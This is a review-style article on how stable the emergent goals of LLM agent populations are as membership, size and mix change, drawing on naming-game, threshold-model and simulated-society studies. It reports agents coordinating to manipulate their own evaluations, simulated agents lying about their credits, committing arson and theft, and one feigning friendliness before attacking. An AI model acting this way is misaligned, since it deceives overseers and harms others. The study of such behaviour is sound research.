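# Stability of emergent collective goals under changing populations of AI agents

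## What is a collective goal, and what would it mean to keep it fixed?

A collective goal is an aim that usefully predicts what a group does as a whole, whether or not any member holds that aim. Ant colonies and markets can have one, and so can groups of AI agents. Researchers want to know whether a goal can arise in such groups without anyone assigning it, and whether those in charge could then keep it the same while the membership changes. Membership can change faster and more cheaply than in any human organisation, because an operator can start a thousand copies of one agent or replace every member with a newer model.

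An agent is a system that chooses actions to carry out a task. Today it is usually a program built around a large language model, a neural network that produces text. The program sends the model a prompt, which is a written description of the task and the situation, and turns the model's reply into an action such as a search, a payment or a message. It then adds the result to the next prompt, along with some record of earlier steps, and repeats the cycle. These agents coordinate mainly in ordinary language. *Towards a Science of Collective AI* (2026) identifies this as a difference from biological collectives such as insect colonies, which use much simpler signals.

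A population here is a set of agents that can affect one another. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) write in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* that populations of language-model agents already work in finance, defence, social media and personal assistance. On Moltbook, a social platform for agents only, hundreds of thousands of them have sorted themselves into communities.

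### Goals that no member holds

The definition of a collective goal above follows *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), which uses the philosopher Daniel Dennett's test of ascribing a goal to something only when doing so helps to predict its behavior. For example, a single termite may be unable to build a mound, and it makes little sense to say that it aims to build one. But an observer can predict the colony's behavior well by assuming that the colony aims to build a mound, so the mound counts as the colony's goal. The paper also imagines a group of moderation bots on a social network. Each bot's task is to raise engagement or filter out unwelcome content, and together the bots push users' political views steadily in one direction.

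In 2025, Hammond and colleagues knew of no such case among advanced agents. One occurred in July 2026, when about 1,200 agents at OpenAI organised efforts to manipulate their own evaluations.

A collective goal is emergent if it arises from the members' interactions, nobody assigned it, and no member has it alone. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses a closely related term, "emergent collective agency", for new goals or capabilities that no single agent in a population possesses. Goals and capabilities can occur separately, however, since a group may tend towards a goal that it is far too weak to reach.

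The predictive test may be too permissive. Any system can be described as an agent that is indifferent between all outcomes, so a definition that allows empty goals counts every system as an agent. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) therefore also requires that an agent's behaviour change when its circumstances change. It then compares two causal models of the same situation, a detailed one that contains every member and a coarse one in which a single agent stands for the group. The group counts as a collective agent if the coarse model matches the detailed one and still matches it after someone intervenes on the members.

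Their simplest case is the actor-critic design, which is common in machine learning. The actor picks actions that the critic will rate highly, and the critic's only objective is to make its ratings accurate. Neither part has the objective of maximising reward, but Jørgensen and colleagues proved that the pair, modelled as one agent, does maximise it.

A second test, in simulation, is more relevant to stability. Five countries with 1,000 citizens in total voted on how much to pollute. The researchers shifted the citizens' preferences and checked whether a model that treated each country as a single agent could predict the new pollution levels. Under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, a voting rule that charges voters for the effect of their vote on everyone else, the model's error was 95% lower than that of a forecast of no change. Under median voting it was 89% lower. When a randomly chosen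 citizen decided for the whole country, the model did 9% worse than the forecast of no change. The simulation is a toy, but it shows that the rule for combining individual choices can determine whether a group behaves as if it has a goal.

A group's behaviour seldom identifies a single goal. Two descriptions of the goal may fit everything the group has done so far and imply different behaviour only when the membership changes. If the group then behaves differently, an observer cannot easily tell whether the goal changed or the earlier description was always wrong.

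### Assigned objectives and conventions

Many groups of agents have a goal because somebody assigned them one. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) describes a software team of a planner, an executor and a reviewer that exists only to produce code. The operator can look up this assigned objective in the prompts. A collective goal in the predictive sense may coincide with the assigned objective, drift away from it, or appear in a group that was never assigned one.

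A convention is a shared way of acting that each agent follows because the others do. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) uses greetings as its usual example and stresses that conventions are arbitrary, because another pattern would have worked as well. A convention becomes a norm once other agents or an authority will punish those who break it. Conventions can serve a collective goal, as a common file format serves a joint project, but an observer can infer little about the project's purpose from the format.

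The distinction between conventions and goals matters because much of the controlled research on populations of language-model agents has measured conventions, which are easy to count. Findings about whether a shared word survives apply to shared goals only by analogy, and that analogy has to be justified in each case.

### When a population is a governed society

Keeping a goal fixed requires a governing body, meaning someone or something that can set and enforce rules for a population. It may be a human organisation, a layer of software, or a group of agents. On a commercial platform, it is typically the company that runs the platform and decides what agents may do, what each agent can see, and what happens to an agent that breaks the rules.

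Lee and colleagues propose four properties that turn a population into a society, and they illustrate each with a system that lacks it. First, members need objectives of their own, which they could pursue even against the interests of the whole. The planner, executor and reviewer have no such objectives. Second, members need common rules. Agents on the open internet with no shared protocol and no way to settle disputes do not qualify, however often they interact. Third, members need autonomy. Trading programs that only execute a fixed strategy lack it, so if they form a society at all, it is a society of the firms behind them. Fourth, a society needs both scale and sustained interaction. Three agents negotiating a price are too few, and a chatbot that serves billions of separate users has scale but lacks sustained interaction.

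Lee and colleagues judge that no AI agent society yet meets this standard. Moltbook is large enough, but outsiders cannot tell how much its agents act on their own and how much their users prompt them. The standard is stricter than a collective goal requires. Termites, for example, would probably not meet its requirement for individual objectives. The standard does help identify what an experiment leaves out, since a study with strong rules and two agents, or with thousands of agents and no rules, can answer only part of the question about governance.

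### What can change, and what "fixed" can mean

A population can change in four ways. It can grow or shrink. Its composition can shift, as the kinds of agents in it or their proportions change. Newcomers can replace existing members (turnover). And the pattern of who interacts with whom can change even if the members stay the same.

Replacing agents and changing the population's composition overlap less than they seem to. An operator who shuts down an agent and starts a fresh copy of the same model keeps the composition the same but erases what the agent had learned about its partners. An update to the underlying model changes the composition with no visible arrivals or departures. Human institutions rely heavily on lasting identities and reputations, as Törnberg (2026) points out in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, and neither is secure when operators can copy, replace or reconfigure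 the members.

Changing which agents can interact can change the convention a population adopts, even when the agents and rules stay the same. Passaro and colleagues simulated agents that chose between "she" and "he" with probabilities taken from GPT-4o. In populations of 1,000 where any two agents could meet, "she" became the common word in 95% of runs. When each agent could meet only the same four neighbours, "he" became the common word in 71%. Such reversals were rare, occurring in two of 42 combinations of model and word pair.

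It helps to write the dependence down. Let *Y* be the collective outcome, what the group does as a whole. Then

*Y* = *F*(*P*, *W*, *R*)

where *P* is the population (how many agents of each kind, and what they remember), *W* is the pattern of who meets whom, and *R* is the set of rules. Turnover and changes in number or composition all act through *P*. The function *F* involves chance, so the same inputs can yield different outcomes on different occasions. A governing body mostly controls *R*. Törnberg makes this the centre of the case for studying institutions: rules turn individual actions into collective results, so the same population can end up in very different places under different rules. The governing body's problem is then to choose *R* so that *Y* stays fixed while *P* and *W* move. But "fixed" could mean at least three things.

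On the strictest reading, the outcome *Y* stays the same no matter who joins or leaves, within the limits that the rules permit. Such a property is called an invariant. "No agent in this population can spend more than its allowance" might be one, if the payment software blocks every larger transfer. Invariants tend to describe what a group will not do, because it is much easier to build software that blocks an action than software that guarantees a result.

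Under a looser reading, *Y* can change as long as it later returns to what it was. For example, the arrival of a hundred newcomers might disrupt the group's behaviour until they learn to act like everyone else. Stability then depends on how large a disturbance the group can recover from and how long recovery takes. A group might recover its goal after losing a tenth of its members but not after losing half.

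On the third reading the outcome may move for good, and what stays put is the criterion that selects it. The pollution model of Jørgensen and colleagues contains a neat instance. A country there gains *Aq* − *Bq*² − *DQ*² from emitting an amount *q* when the world total is *Q*, and its best choice works out as

*q* = *A*/(2*B*) − (*D*/*B*)*Q*

With *A* = 10, *B* = 1 and *D* = 0.1, if changes among the other countries' citizens push the equilibrium world total from 10 to 20, this country cuts its own emissions from 4 to 3. Its preferences are the same, and it is responding to the higher world total. Someone who watches only emissions will wrongly report that its preferences have changed.

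For most purposes, a governing body should want a fixed criterion, since a group that keeps doing the same thing when conditions change is often failing at its task. A fixed criterion is also the hardest to check. Researchers can test an invariant against a log of actions and time a return, but they have to infer a criterion from behaviour, which leaves room for ambiguity.

### Equilibrium, and why stability is no virtue in itself

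A population is in equilibrium when it stays in its present state unless something outside disturbs it, typically because no agent gains by acting differently while the others carry on as before. In equilibrium, a pattern of behavior, good or bad, can outlast the agents that follow it because each newcomer faces the same incentives as the agent it replaced.

*In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) discusses the race for speed among high-frequency trading firms, which profit by reacting to price changes milliseconds before their rivals. A dedicated fibre-optic cable between Chicago and New York cut the round trip from 16 to 13 milliseconds, and microwave links soon made the cable obsolete by cutting it to 8.5. The opportunities for profit remained, but capturing them became more expensive. Any firm that held back would lose to the first one that didn't. The race would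 continue even if every firm in the market were replaced, so it is about as stable under turnover as a collective pattern can be, even though it is largely a waste of money. Changing the rules would end it, for instance by replacing continuous trading with auctions held at short intervals.

The race has only one possible outcome, but pricing algorithms can settle on many. In simulations by Calvano and colleagues, which Anagnou and Salge compare with the trading case, learning algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level and to punish any undercutting with a temporary price war. Across 1,000 runs with identical settings, they arrived at different prices depending on the history of each run. These prices were stable, so buyers would have stayed worse off. Punishment can sustain almost any behaviour, whether or not it benefits the group. In another experiment, agents were instructed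 to be very bold and vengeful. In two of the ten runs, nearly all of them cheated, and those that punished cheating were themselves punished.

So a governing body needs to know which kind of stability a group has. If the structure of the interaction allows only one outcome, new members will not change it, though new rules might. If several outcomes are possible, the group may switch between them even when the rules stay the same.

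The naming game is the standard laboratory model of that second situation. In its classical form, each agent starts with an empty list of words. At every step, a randomly chosen speaker says a word to a randomly chosen listener. If the listener already has the word, both agents delete all their other words; if not, the listener adds it. *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (2026) notes that when all *N* agents can meet one another, the time to full agreement grows roughly as *N* to the power 3/2.

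Ashery and colleagues adapted the game to language models. Two agents, drawn at random from 24, each choose a name from a pool of ten letters without seeing the other's choice. Both gain 100 points if the names match and lose 50 if they differ. Each agent's prompt contains both players' choices and the scores from its last five rounds, along with an instruction to maximise its own points. The prompt does not mention a population.

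Suppose there are only two words, A and B, and a share *p* of the possible partners say A. An agent that says A earns 100*p* − 50(1 − *p*) = 150*p* − 50 points on average, and one that says B earns 100 − 150*p*. A earns more when *p* is above one half. Everyone saying A is therefore a stable equilibrium, as is everyone saying B, while an even split is an unstable one. With ten words there are ten such states of full agreement. The models can reach agreement without doing this calculation. In the case that Ashery and colleagues broke down step by step, agents of the model Llama 3.1 repeated a word after a match 99.4% of the time and switched after a mismatch 97.3% of the time, and simple habits like these favour whichever word is already ahead. Populations of three of the four models tested had a common word by about the fifteenth round of play, and the fourth, an older model, took longer.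 The populations kept their common word when there was no outside interference.

By Hammond's test, agreement counts as a collective goal of such a population, but the particular letter is only a convention. Assuming that the group is heading for agreement predicts its behaviour well, although no agent has the task of producing agreement across the group. If something later switches everyone from one letter to another, the outcome has changed but the criterion, agreement, has stayed fixed.

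However, the experimenters wrote the points into the prompt, and Anagnou and Salge object that the results follow largely from that payoff. The results show that language models can sustain a convention when they earn points for it, but they don't show what the same models would settle on without points. An agent that buys supplies for a firm may have only an instruction to get a good deal and a trained habit of being helpful to the seller. No payoff table predicts what a large population of such agents would end up doing.

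## How do the mix and number of agents change what a group pursues?

No payoff table predicts what a large population of agents will do. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that giving each agent a correctly specified goal is not enough to determine it either, because a system of many agents can subordinate its members' goals, whether through conflict between agents or through the combined effect of agents that are not in conflict.

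Conflict between members is the more familiar way for a group's goals to change. In 2010 the US Department of Agriculture ran a campaign to get Americans to eat more cheese while the Food and Drug Administration, part of the same government, ran one to get them to eat less saturated fat. Hendrycks expects something similar when an AI agent splits a task among other agents, as a chief executive delegates to departments. The parts may not add up to the original goal. The agents that receive them may also pursue aims of their own, such as gaining influence or staying in operation, at the expense of the task.

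Giving every agent the same goal would remove the conflict, but the outcome could still go wrong. Hendrycks concludes that "steering an AI agent is not the same as steering the system". When every fisher wants a large catch, together they can wipe out the fish, which none of them wants. In the economist Thomas Schelling's model of housing, a city can become highly segregated even though all its residents want some diversity.

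"The same goal" is ambiguous here, though. The fishers share a goal only in the sense that each wants a large catch for himself, and none is trying to preserve the fishery. If every agent cared about the overall result instead, much of the problem would disappear, because no agent would gain by harming the whole. But agents that want the same overall result still have to guess what the others will do, and they can get stuck in a poor equilibrium.

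Hendrycks argues from examples in biology, government and markets. These examples make it plausible that a population of well-specified agents could go wrong, but they don't show how much the population would have to change for that to happen.

### One person in a hundred

A very small change in the mix of agents can change what a group pursues. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, imagined 100 people in a square where a riot might break out. Each has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins in. One person has threshold 0 and will riot alone, one has threshold 1, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins in, then the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

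If someone with threshold 2 replaces the person with threshold 1, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody is willing to be the second rioter, and the riot ends there. The average threshold has risen from 49.5 to 49.51. Granovetter remarks that newspapers would report a crowd of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the second.

In general, let *F*(*x*) be the share of the crowd with a threshold of *x* or less, and *r*(*t*) the share rioting at time *t*. Then

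*r*(*t* + 1) = *F*(*r*(*t*))

and the riot stops growing when *F*(*r*) = *r*. In the altered crowd this already happens at one rioter. The jump does not depend on the artificial ladder of thresholds from 0 to 99. Granovetter also took thresholds from a bell curve with an average of 25 and varied only its spread. As the standard deviation rose to about 12.2, the final number of rioters crept up to about six. Just beyond that point it leapt to nearly 100.

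Chance arrivals can have the same effect. If thresholds across a city are spread evenly from 0 to 99 and crowds of 100 gather at random, Granovetter calculates that 37% of the crowds contain nobody with threshold 0, so no riot starts. Another 14% contain one such person but nobody with threshold 1. About half of the crowds therefore end with one rioter or none, although all of them come from the same population. The full riot is also less robust than the outcome with a single rioter. When Granovetter let people be influenced more by friends than by strangers, the full riot usually shrank to a single rioter, while the crowd that had stopped at one rioter rarely exceeded ten.

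An AI agent may have a threshold of this kind for ignoring a rule or joining a boycott of a supplier. If so, an operator who replaces one agent with a slightly more cautious model could stop a cascade that had always spread fully before, and the opposite replacement could start one. Past behaviour would give little warning, since changing a single agent may be enough to cause a cascade in a population that has never had one.

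But Granovetter's people are unrealistically exact. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, made the decision slightly random. A person with threshold *T*, in a crowd where *L* percent have already joined, takes part with probability

1 / (1 + e^(*m*(*T* − *L*)))

They mostly set *m* to 0.2, which makes people deviate from their thresholds about 3% of the time on average. They then drew 100 crowds of 100 people from the bell curve at its critical spread. When people followed their thresholds exactly, almost everyone rioted in a quarter of the crowds, but not in the rest. Adding the slight randomness made the outcome more predictable. Practically everyone in every crowd was rioting within 25 steps, because someone always happened to join before their threshold was reached, which kept the riot growing.

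Language-model agents usually choose with some randomness too, so this version is probably closer to them. It offers a governing body only limited reassurance, because the randomness made outcomes only modestly more predictable when thresholds were evenly spread, and crowds of ten stayed nearly as unpredictable as before. The randomness also started cascades in crowds that would otherwise have stayed quiet because they had too few instigators, and where it made the outcome certain, that outcome was a riot.

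### Four models apart and together

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026), a study from the AI agent company Emergence AI, compared populations built on different models. It ran five copies of a simulated town for 15 days, each with ten agents. Four of the towns used a single model each, a different one in every town, and the fifth used a mixture of all four. The agents had roles such as engineer or conflict mediator, kept diaries and lasting memories, and could use more than 120 tools, some only in certain places. They could propose new rules at the town hall, where 70% approval was enough to pass one. An agent died if its energy ran out or if the others voted to delete it. The agents' instructions prohibited theft, violence, arson, deception and hoarding, but the software allowed them.

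| World | Alive after 15 days | Share of actions that were assaults, thefts or arson | Articles added to the constitution | Confirmed deceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 of 10 | 0% | 32 | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 of 10 | 5.3% | 12 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 of 10 | 4.6% | 0 | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 10 | 0.4% | 0 | 0 |
| Mixed | 3 of 10 | about 1.4% | 15 | 12 |

The Grok agents all died within four days, after a burst of violence and arson. The GPT-5-mini agents broke few rules but also died. They never cast a vote, so they cannot have deleted one another and must have run out of energy. The Gemini agents broke rules at the highest rate and survived. A low crime rate was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for survival. Moneywise reports 683 crimes in the Gemini world and 204 in the Grok world, while the headline of *Researchers let AI models run a simulated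 society* (Angelo, 2026) gives 180 for Grok. The Gemini total is much larger mainly because the Gemini agents lived longer.

The Claude world looks best on most measures, but it also had the most confirmed deceptions: 18, not counting 11 more that were part of experiments the agents had declared. Typically, an agent asked the others for help, saying it had no credits left and would soon shut down, when the town's ledger showed that it still had credits. The agents cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, and 98% of the votes were in favour. Akkil and colleagues consider anything above 85% a sign of rubber-stamping, though they count the volume of voting as evidence of real engagement.

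Survival and crime are outcomes, so they are only indirect evidence of what a group was pursuing. By the predictive test, the Claude world has the best claim to a collective goal. An observer who assumed that this group aimed to extend its own rules would have predicted its behaviour well. The same assumption would have been wrong for the GPT-5-mini world, even though it had the same town hall. It would also have worked less well for the mixed world, which had the most voting of all but where only about half of the votes were in favour. The mixed world's survivors passed a proposal to create a new agent, and two of them published a letter welcoming it, but the agent never appeared.

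Some models also broke rules at different rates in the mixed world than in worlds where every agent ran on the same model. The mixed world had three agents each on Gemini and Grok and two each on Claude and GPT-5-mini. Grok's rate of rule-breaking fell from 4.6% in its own world to 0.4%, and Gemini's fell from 5.3% to 4.2%. Claude's rose from zero to 0.04% (three violations in 8,168 actions), and GPT-5-mini's hardly changed. If each model had kept the rate from its own world, the mixed world would have had about 385 violations. It had 237, and two of the Gemini agents committed 216 of them.

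Akkil and colleagues call this normative drift, meaning that the norms of the surrounding population partly determine how an agent behaves. They attribute Grok's improvement to a law-abiding majority, but elsewhere they describe the majority in the same world as one with many violations. The first description fits the agents better, since eight of the ten rarely broke a rule, but agents in that town would still have seen a great deal of arson. Another weakness of the comparison is that Grok's rate in its own world comes from a society that collapsed in four days, and agents in a collapsing society may behave worse whatever their neighbours are like.

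Deception changed in a way that Akkil and colleagues do not discuss. Ten Claude agents produced 18 confirmed cases in their own world. At that rate, the two Claude agents in the mixed world would have produced three or four, but they produced none. Gemini agents accounted for ten of the 12 cases there. With numbers this small, the difference could be due to chance. If it isn't, the mixture that made Claude agents very slightly more criminal also made them more honest, so it is too simple to describe the other agents as "better" or "worse" company.

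All these figures come from one run of each world, although Akkil and colleagues ran each configuration several times. They report that the general character of each world stayed the same across runs while the numbers varied. They make no statistical claims about which model is better, and they used the cheaper versions of each company's models.

### Changing the members' values

Models from different companies differ in many ways at once, in skill as well as in values. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Human Values Matter*, kept the model the same and changed only the values in its instructions. They placed 25 agents built on GPT-4o in a simulated community called CIVA. Each day an agent chose a factory to work in or did something else, such as exploring, giving resources away, attacking another agent or raising a new one. It also had to consume about one unit of resources to stay alive.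 A factory with *n* workers produced

*C* / (1 + e^(−0.3(*n* − 6)))

where *C* is its capacity, and the workers shared the output equally. The three factories had a combined capacity of 25 units a day, about what 25 agents needed, so the community started with no slack beyond its savings.

Zhang and colleagues took the values they tested from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose list of ten basic human values includes benevolence, power and tradition. For each value, they ran some communities in which every agent's instructions emphasised it and others in which every agent's instructions removed it. Some values, such as conformity, made almost no difference to how many agents survived. But removing benevolence or security made the population collapse quickly, and emphasising power or stimulation kept it low for the whole run. Removing tradition led to a brief boom and a somewhat larger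 community.

The collapses were abrupt because a community that fell below a critical size kept shrinking until it died out. Presumably, too few workers were left to run the factories efficiently. Zhang and colleagues found this critical size by working out whether a community of each size tended to grow or shrink. They also found a larger size at which the community held steady. The gap between the two sizes is the number of agents a community can lose and still recover. It was 19 with unmodified agents, 21.4 without tradition, 11.2 without power and 5.4 without benevolence. A community without benevolence could therefore die out after a loss that an unmodified one would have survived.

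The community became more fragile without power but stayed small with too much of it. Betrayal and deception help explain why it stayed small, since both were more frequent where the instructions emphasised power, with a correlation of 0.87 for each. In a community without benevolence, one agent picked out a weaker neighbour, sent it reassuring messages and then attacked, although its instructions never mentioned deception. But benevolence went with more flattery and slightly lower output per agent.

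Emphasising tradition made the agents more cooperative and their holdings more equal, but it also made the community smaller. Tradition is therefore harmful if judged by population alone, though a governing body that cared about fairness might still choose it.

In practice, only some agents in a population might have the troublesome value. When Zhang and colleagues varied the share, survival fell abruptly once about 25% of agents lacked benevolence, or once about 75% emphasised power. Granovetter described this kind of composition effect, although the jumps here come at much larger shares than one in a hundred.

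These percentages are rough. Zhang and colleagues tested shares 25 points apart, and their scores for cooperation, equality and communication are averages of three runs. For the population results, they mention only "multiple trials". They found similar patterns with a Mistral model, but the points of collapse differed, and they caution against treating those points as universal constants.

### Adding more of the same agent

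A population can also change its behaviour just by growing. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* with the naming game, in which pairs of agents earn points for choosing the same word. They used two words instead of ten, and every agent in a population was a copy of the same model. Running a language model for each choice of thousands of agents would have been very expensive, so they measured how likely a model was to pick each word given each of the 1,365 possible memories of its last five rounds, then simulated the agents from these probabilities. The simulations closely matched games played by the models themselves.

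They first tested 11 word pairs on four models, running each pair 1,000 times per model with groups of 24 agents. Groups could exaggerate or reverse a preference that single agents had, or produce one that they lacked. Results also differed between models. Given the words "her" and "his", populations of Qwen QwQ-32B and Phi-4 tended to settle on "her", while populations of GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 tended to settle on "his", even though single agents of all four models had nearly the same initial tendencies.

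Flint and colleagues then varied the number of agents. With GPT-4o and the pair "White" and "African", the share of agreeing runs that settled on "African" rose from 60% in groups of three to 72% in groups of ten, 98% in groups of 100, and 100% in groups of 1,000. With all four models, outcomes became more one-sided as the group grew until, past some size, every group that reached agreement chose the same word. That size was two agents for Llama with "short" and "tall", but around 10,000 for Qwen with "Black" and "White". Adding agents could also reverse the bias. A single Llama agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more were more likely to settle on "gay".

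Group size matters because random variation in agents' first choices averages out in larger groups. Suppose that agents choose between two words with no initial preference. Among 24 agents, the share that first says a given word will typically differ from one half by about ten percentage points, and an early lead of that size can decide which word the group adopts. Among 10,000 agents, the typical difference is half a percentage point, so the outcome depends instead on how the model responds to a memory that contains both words. If the model favors one word even slightly after seeing both, that bias affects every agent in every round, and the group eventually adopts that word.

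Flint and colleagues confirmed this with equations for an infinitely large population. In most cases the equations have two possible resting points, one for each word, and sometimes only one is stable. When both are stable, a population of agents with empty memories starts in the region that leads to one of them. A large population then reliably chooses that word because of where it starts, and it could stay at the other word if something moved it there.

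So far, growth has changed only the convention a group adopts, not its collective goal of agreement. Llama populations were an exception. With the word pairs "old" and "young" and "less" and "more", small groups reached agreement, but groups failed to more often as they grew. In the equations for "less" and "more", neither state of full agreement is stable, so a large population drifts away from both and continues to use a mixture. An observer could correctly describe a small group as heading for agreement, but that description would be false of a large group, even if its agents and their instructions were identical to those in the small one.

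These results rest on far more runs than those from the simulated societies. Flint and colleagues used 100,000 runs at each group size to measure how long groups took to agree. But they only tested populations in which any two agents could meet and all agents used the same model. When agents could add a short justification to their choice, bias still grew with group size. The cost of running such games kept the groups small, however, and Flint and colleagues have not yet established whether reversals also occur in these games.

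### How much the set-up decides

A sceptic could argue that all three studies built their results into the set-up. The town in Emergence World came with tools for punching, stealing and burning buildings, and its designers counted these acts as crimes. CIVA had barely enough food. The naming game rewarded agents for agreeing, and its prompt was worded so that the model predicted what "Player 1" would do, partly to avoid triggering the model's safety training.

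Much of this criticism does not apply. The researchers kept the surroundings the same and changed the population, so the surroundings alone cannot explain why the populations behaved differently. For example, tools for arson were available in the Claude world too. The use of a prompt to produce the values does not count against CIVA either, because operators also use prompts to shape the agents they deploy.

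The objection is stronger against applying the findings elsewhere, because a set-up can determine which differences between agents have consequences. Agents that share will obviously matter in a community that is always close to starvation. Zhang and colleagues accept this and describe CIVA as a stress test, whose results may not carry over to a society with plentiful resources or strong institutions. In a town without an energy limit, the GPT-5-mini agents might have survived all 15 days, and the table would then show a quiet and harmless society.

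Further evidence comes from *Emergence, Asymmetry, and Value in AI Networks* (Auber, 2026), in which language-model agents shared a canvas but had no set task. Each agent could paint its own small square and see everyone else's. Auber used the same canvas throughout and never told the agents what to paint, asking them only to observe what was happening and do something together. At first each agent painted its own elaborate picture, and the canvas remained a collage. When Auber limited how much the agents could say in describing the canvas, they began to imitate one another. An added instruction to seek the unexpected led to coherent shared images. In the last phase, the agents also had to predict the canvas and could see how well the others predicted it, and they imitated the best predictors most.

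Auber presents the work as exploratory, and a few sessions cannot establish much. But the work suggests that a general instruction about how to process information can change what a group does as much as a change of model can. If so, a governing body that standardised the models in its population but let users choose the prompts would control only part of the population's composition.

The small size of the groups is another reason for caution about the simulated societies. Macy and Evtushenko found groups of ten to be far less predictable than groups of 100, and in the naming game luck had the most influence in small groups. Emergence World had ten agents per town and CIVA had 25. At that scale the same population can plausibly have quite different outcomes, so one run, or three, is weak evidence about what a particular mixture will do. The contrast between all ten agents surviving and all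 ten dying is hard to attribute to luck when it recurs in every repetition. But luck could explain why the mixed world had three survivors, and another run might leave one or six.

Larger populations may be more predictable, but a small trial does not show what they will do. Akkil and colleagues therefore want developers to test models in the mixtures they will operate in, and Flint and colleagues warn that some risks may appear only at particular population sizes. For example, an operator who tested 24 Qwen agents on "Black" and "White" would see each word win some of the time and might reasonably conclude that the system had no fixed preference, but with 10,000 of the same agents, one word would win every time.

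## How many dissenting agents does it take to overturn a convention?

A population that always settles on the same word may still give it up later if some agents refuse to use it. Researchers call agents that keep to one option whatever the others do a committed minority. The tipping point is the share of these agents above which everyone else switches. A governing body could treat the tipping point as a safety margin, because it indicates how many hostile or badly configured newcomers the population could absorb. Measured tipping points for language-model agents range from zero to the entire population.

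### Where a group's preference comes from

In Ashery and colleagues' naming game, 24 agents agreed on one of ten letters. The researchers used the same game to measure tipping points. Groups of 200 agents also reached agreement, as did groups that chose from the whole alphabet. Some letters won much more often than others, even with models whose agents showed no preference among the ten letters on their first choice.

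To find out why, Ashery and colleagues limited the choice to two letters, Q and M, and recorded which letter Llama 3.1 chose given each possible memory. With an empty memory it chose M 50.8% of the time, statistically no different from chance. After one round it still treated the letters almost alike.

The bias appeared in the third round. An agent that has failed twice, first saying M to a partner who said Q and then Q to a partner who said M, goes back to M 85% of the time. An agent that failed with Q first and then with M goes back to Q only 45% of the time. Averaged over the eight most likely memories, agents now choose M 56% of the time. Their partners therefore see M more often, match on it more often and repeat it, and all 40 populations of this model ended on M. The version of the model without instruction training also developed a bias, so instruction training can't be the only cause.

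### From one agent in 48 to two in three

For the committed-minority test, Ashery and colleagues started each population in full agreement, with only the established letter in each agent's memory. They then had some agents always say the other letter, and looked for the smallest number of these agents that made the rest switch.

| Model | Fresh populations that settled on M | Dissenters needed to overturn M | Dissenters needed to overturn Q |
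|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 36 of 40 | 16 of 24 (67%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |
| Llama 3 | 40 of 40 | 6 of 48 (13%) | 1 of 48 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 40 of 40 | 10 of 24 (42%) | 0 of 24 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26 of 40 | 5 of 24 (21%) | 5 of 24 (21%) |

In the three Llama models, the letter that populations preferred was harder to overturn. Llama 3.1 populations abandoned Q without any dissenters, so even unanimous agreement is not always an equilibrium. At the other extreme, 16 dissenters out of 24 are a majority.

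The individual percentages are coarse. One agent in 24 is about four percentage points, so the figure for Claude shows only that the tipping point is between 17% and 21%. The Llama 3 agents also had a shorter memory (three rounds), and Ashery and colleagues ran that test only three times per letter. All four models date from 2023 and 2024, and there is no reason to expect current models to have the same thresholds. The large differences between models are more likely to persist, because later experiments with other models also found them.

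### Why less than half can be enough

With these payoffs, an agent gains by switching only if more than half of its partners use the other word. A minority can still win because each agent judges the population from the few partners it remembers. *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (Mehdizadeh and Hilbert, 2026) compared the choices of agents built on Gemini 2.0 Flash with two standard learning rules. The choices better fit the rule in which an agent expects its partners to repeat their recent behavior and picks the best reply. With two words, this means copying the majority of remembered partners.

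Suppose that every ordinary agent follows this rule with a memory of five. Let *c* be the share of committed dissenters and *x* the share of all choices that go to the dissenting word. Then

*x* = *c* + (1 − *c*)*B*(*x*)

where *B*(*x*) is the chance that at least three of five partners used that word. If 10% of agents are committed, fewer than 1% of the others have a memory in which dissent is the majority, and *x* settles at about 11%. If 25% are committed, about 10% of the others have such a memory. They start to use the new word themselves, which raises *x* to 33%, then to 40%, 49% and on towards 100%. The tipping point for this rule is about 16.5%.

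A longer memory gives each agent a better sample, so fewer agents mistake the minority for the majority. With a memory of 12 and a coin toss to settle ties, the tipping point rises to about 24%, which is very close to the tipping point in human groups. In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. Pairs of players earned money by giving the same name to a pictured face. Once a group had settled on a name, the researchers' confederates began to insist on another.

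In the five groups where confederates made up less than 25%, an average of 6% of the other players were using the new name at the end. In the other five, most players adopted it. The largest minority that failed was 21% and the smallest that succeeded was 25%. In one pair of groups, a single extra confederate made the difference between failure and success. The players' choices were consistent with a memory of the last 9 to 13 rounds.

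Centola and colleagues stress that 25% is not a universal constant. For language models, it isn't a useful first guess either. Three of the four models in the table had the same five-round memory, yet their thresholds ranged from zero to 67%. Most of that variation must come from how each model responds to particular words and histories.

### How a population gets trapped

De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, present a theory that separates a model's own preference from its tendency to follow others. They tested nine models on 100 pairs of opinions, from gun control versus gun rights to cats versus dogs. At each step, one of 50 agents saw a list of everyone else's current opinions and had to choose which opinion to support. Agents kept no memory and received no reward for agreeing. The lack of a reward partly answers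 the objection that Ashery's agents agreed because their prompt offered one. Öz (2026), in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, describes a similar set-up with two meaningless options, also without a reward.

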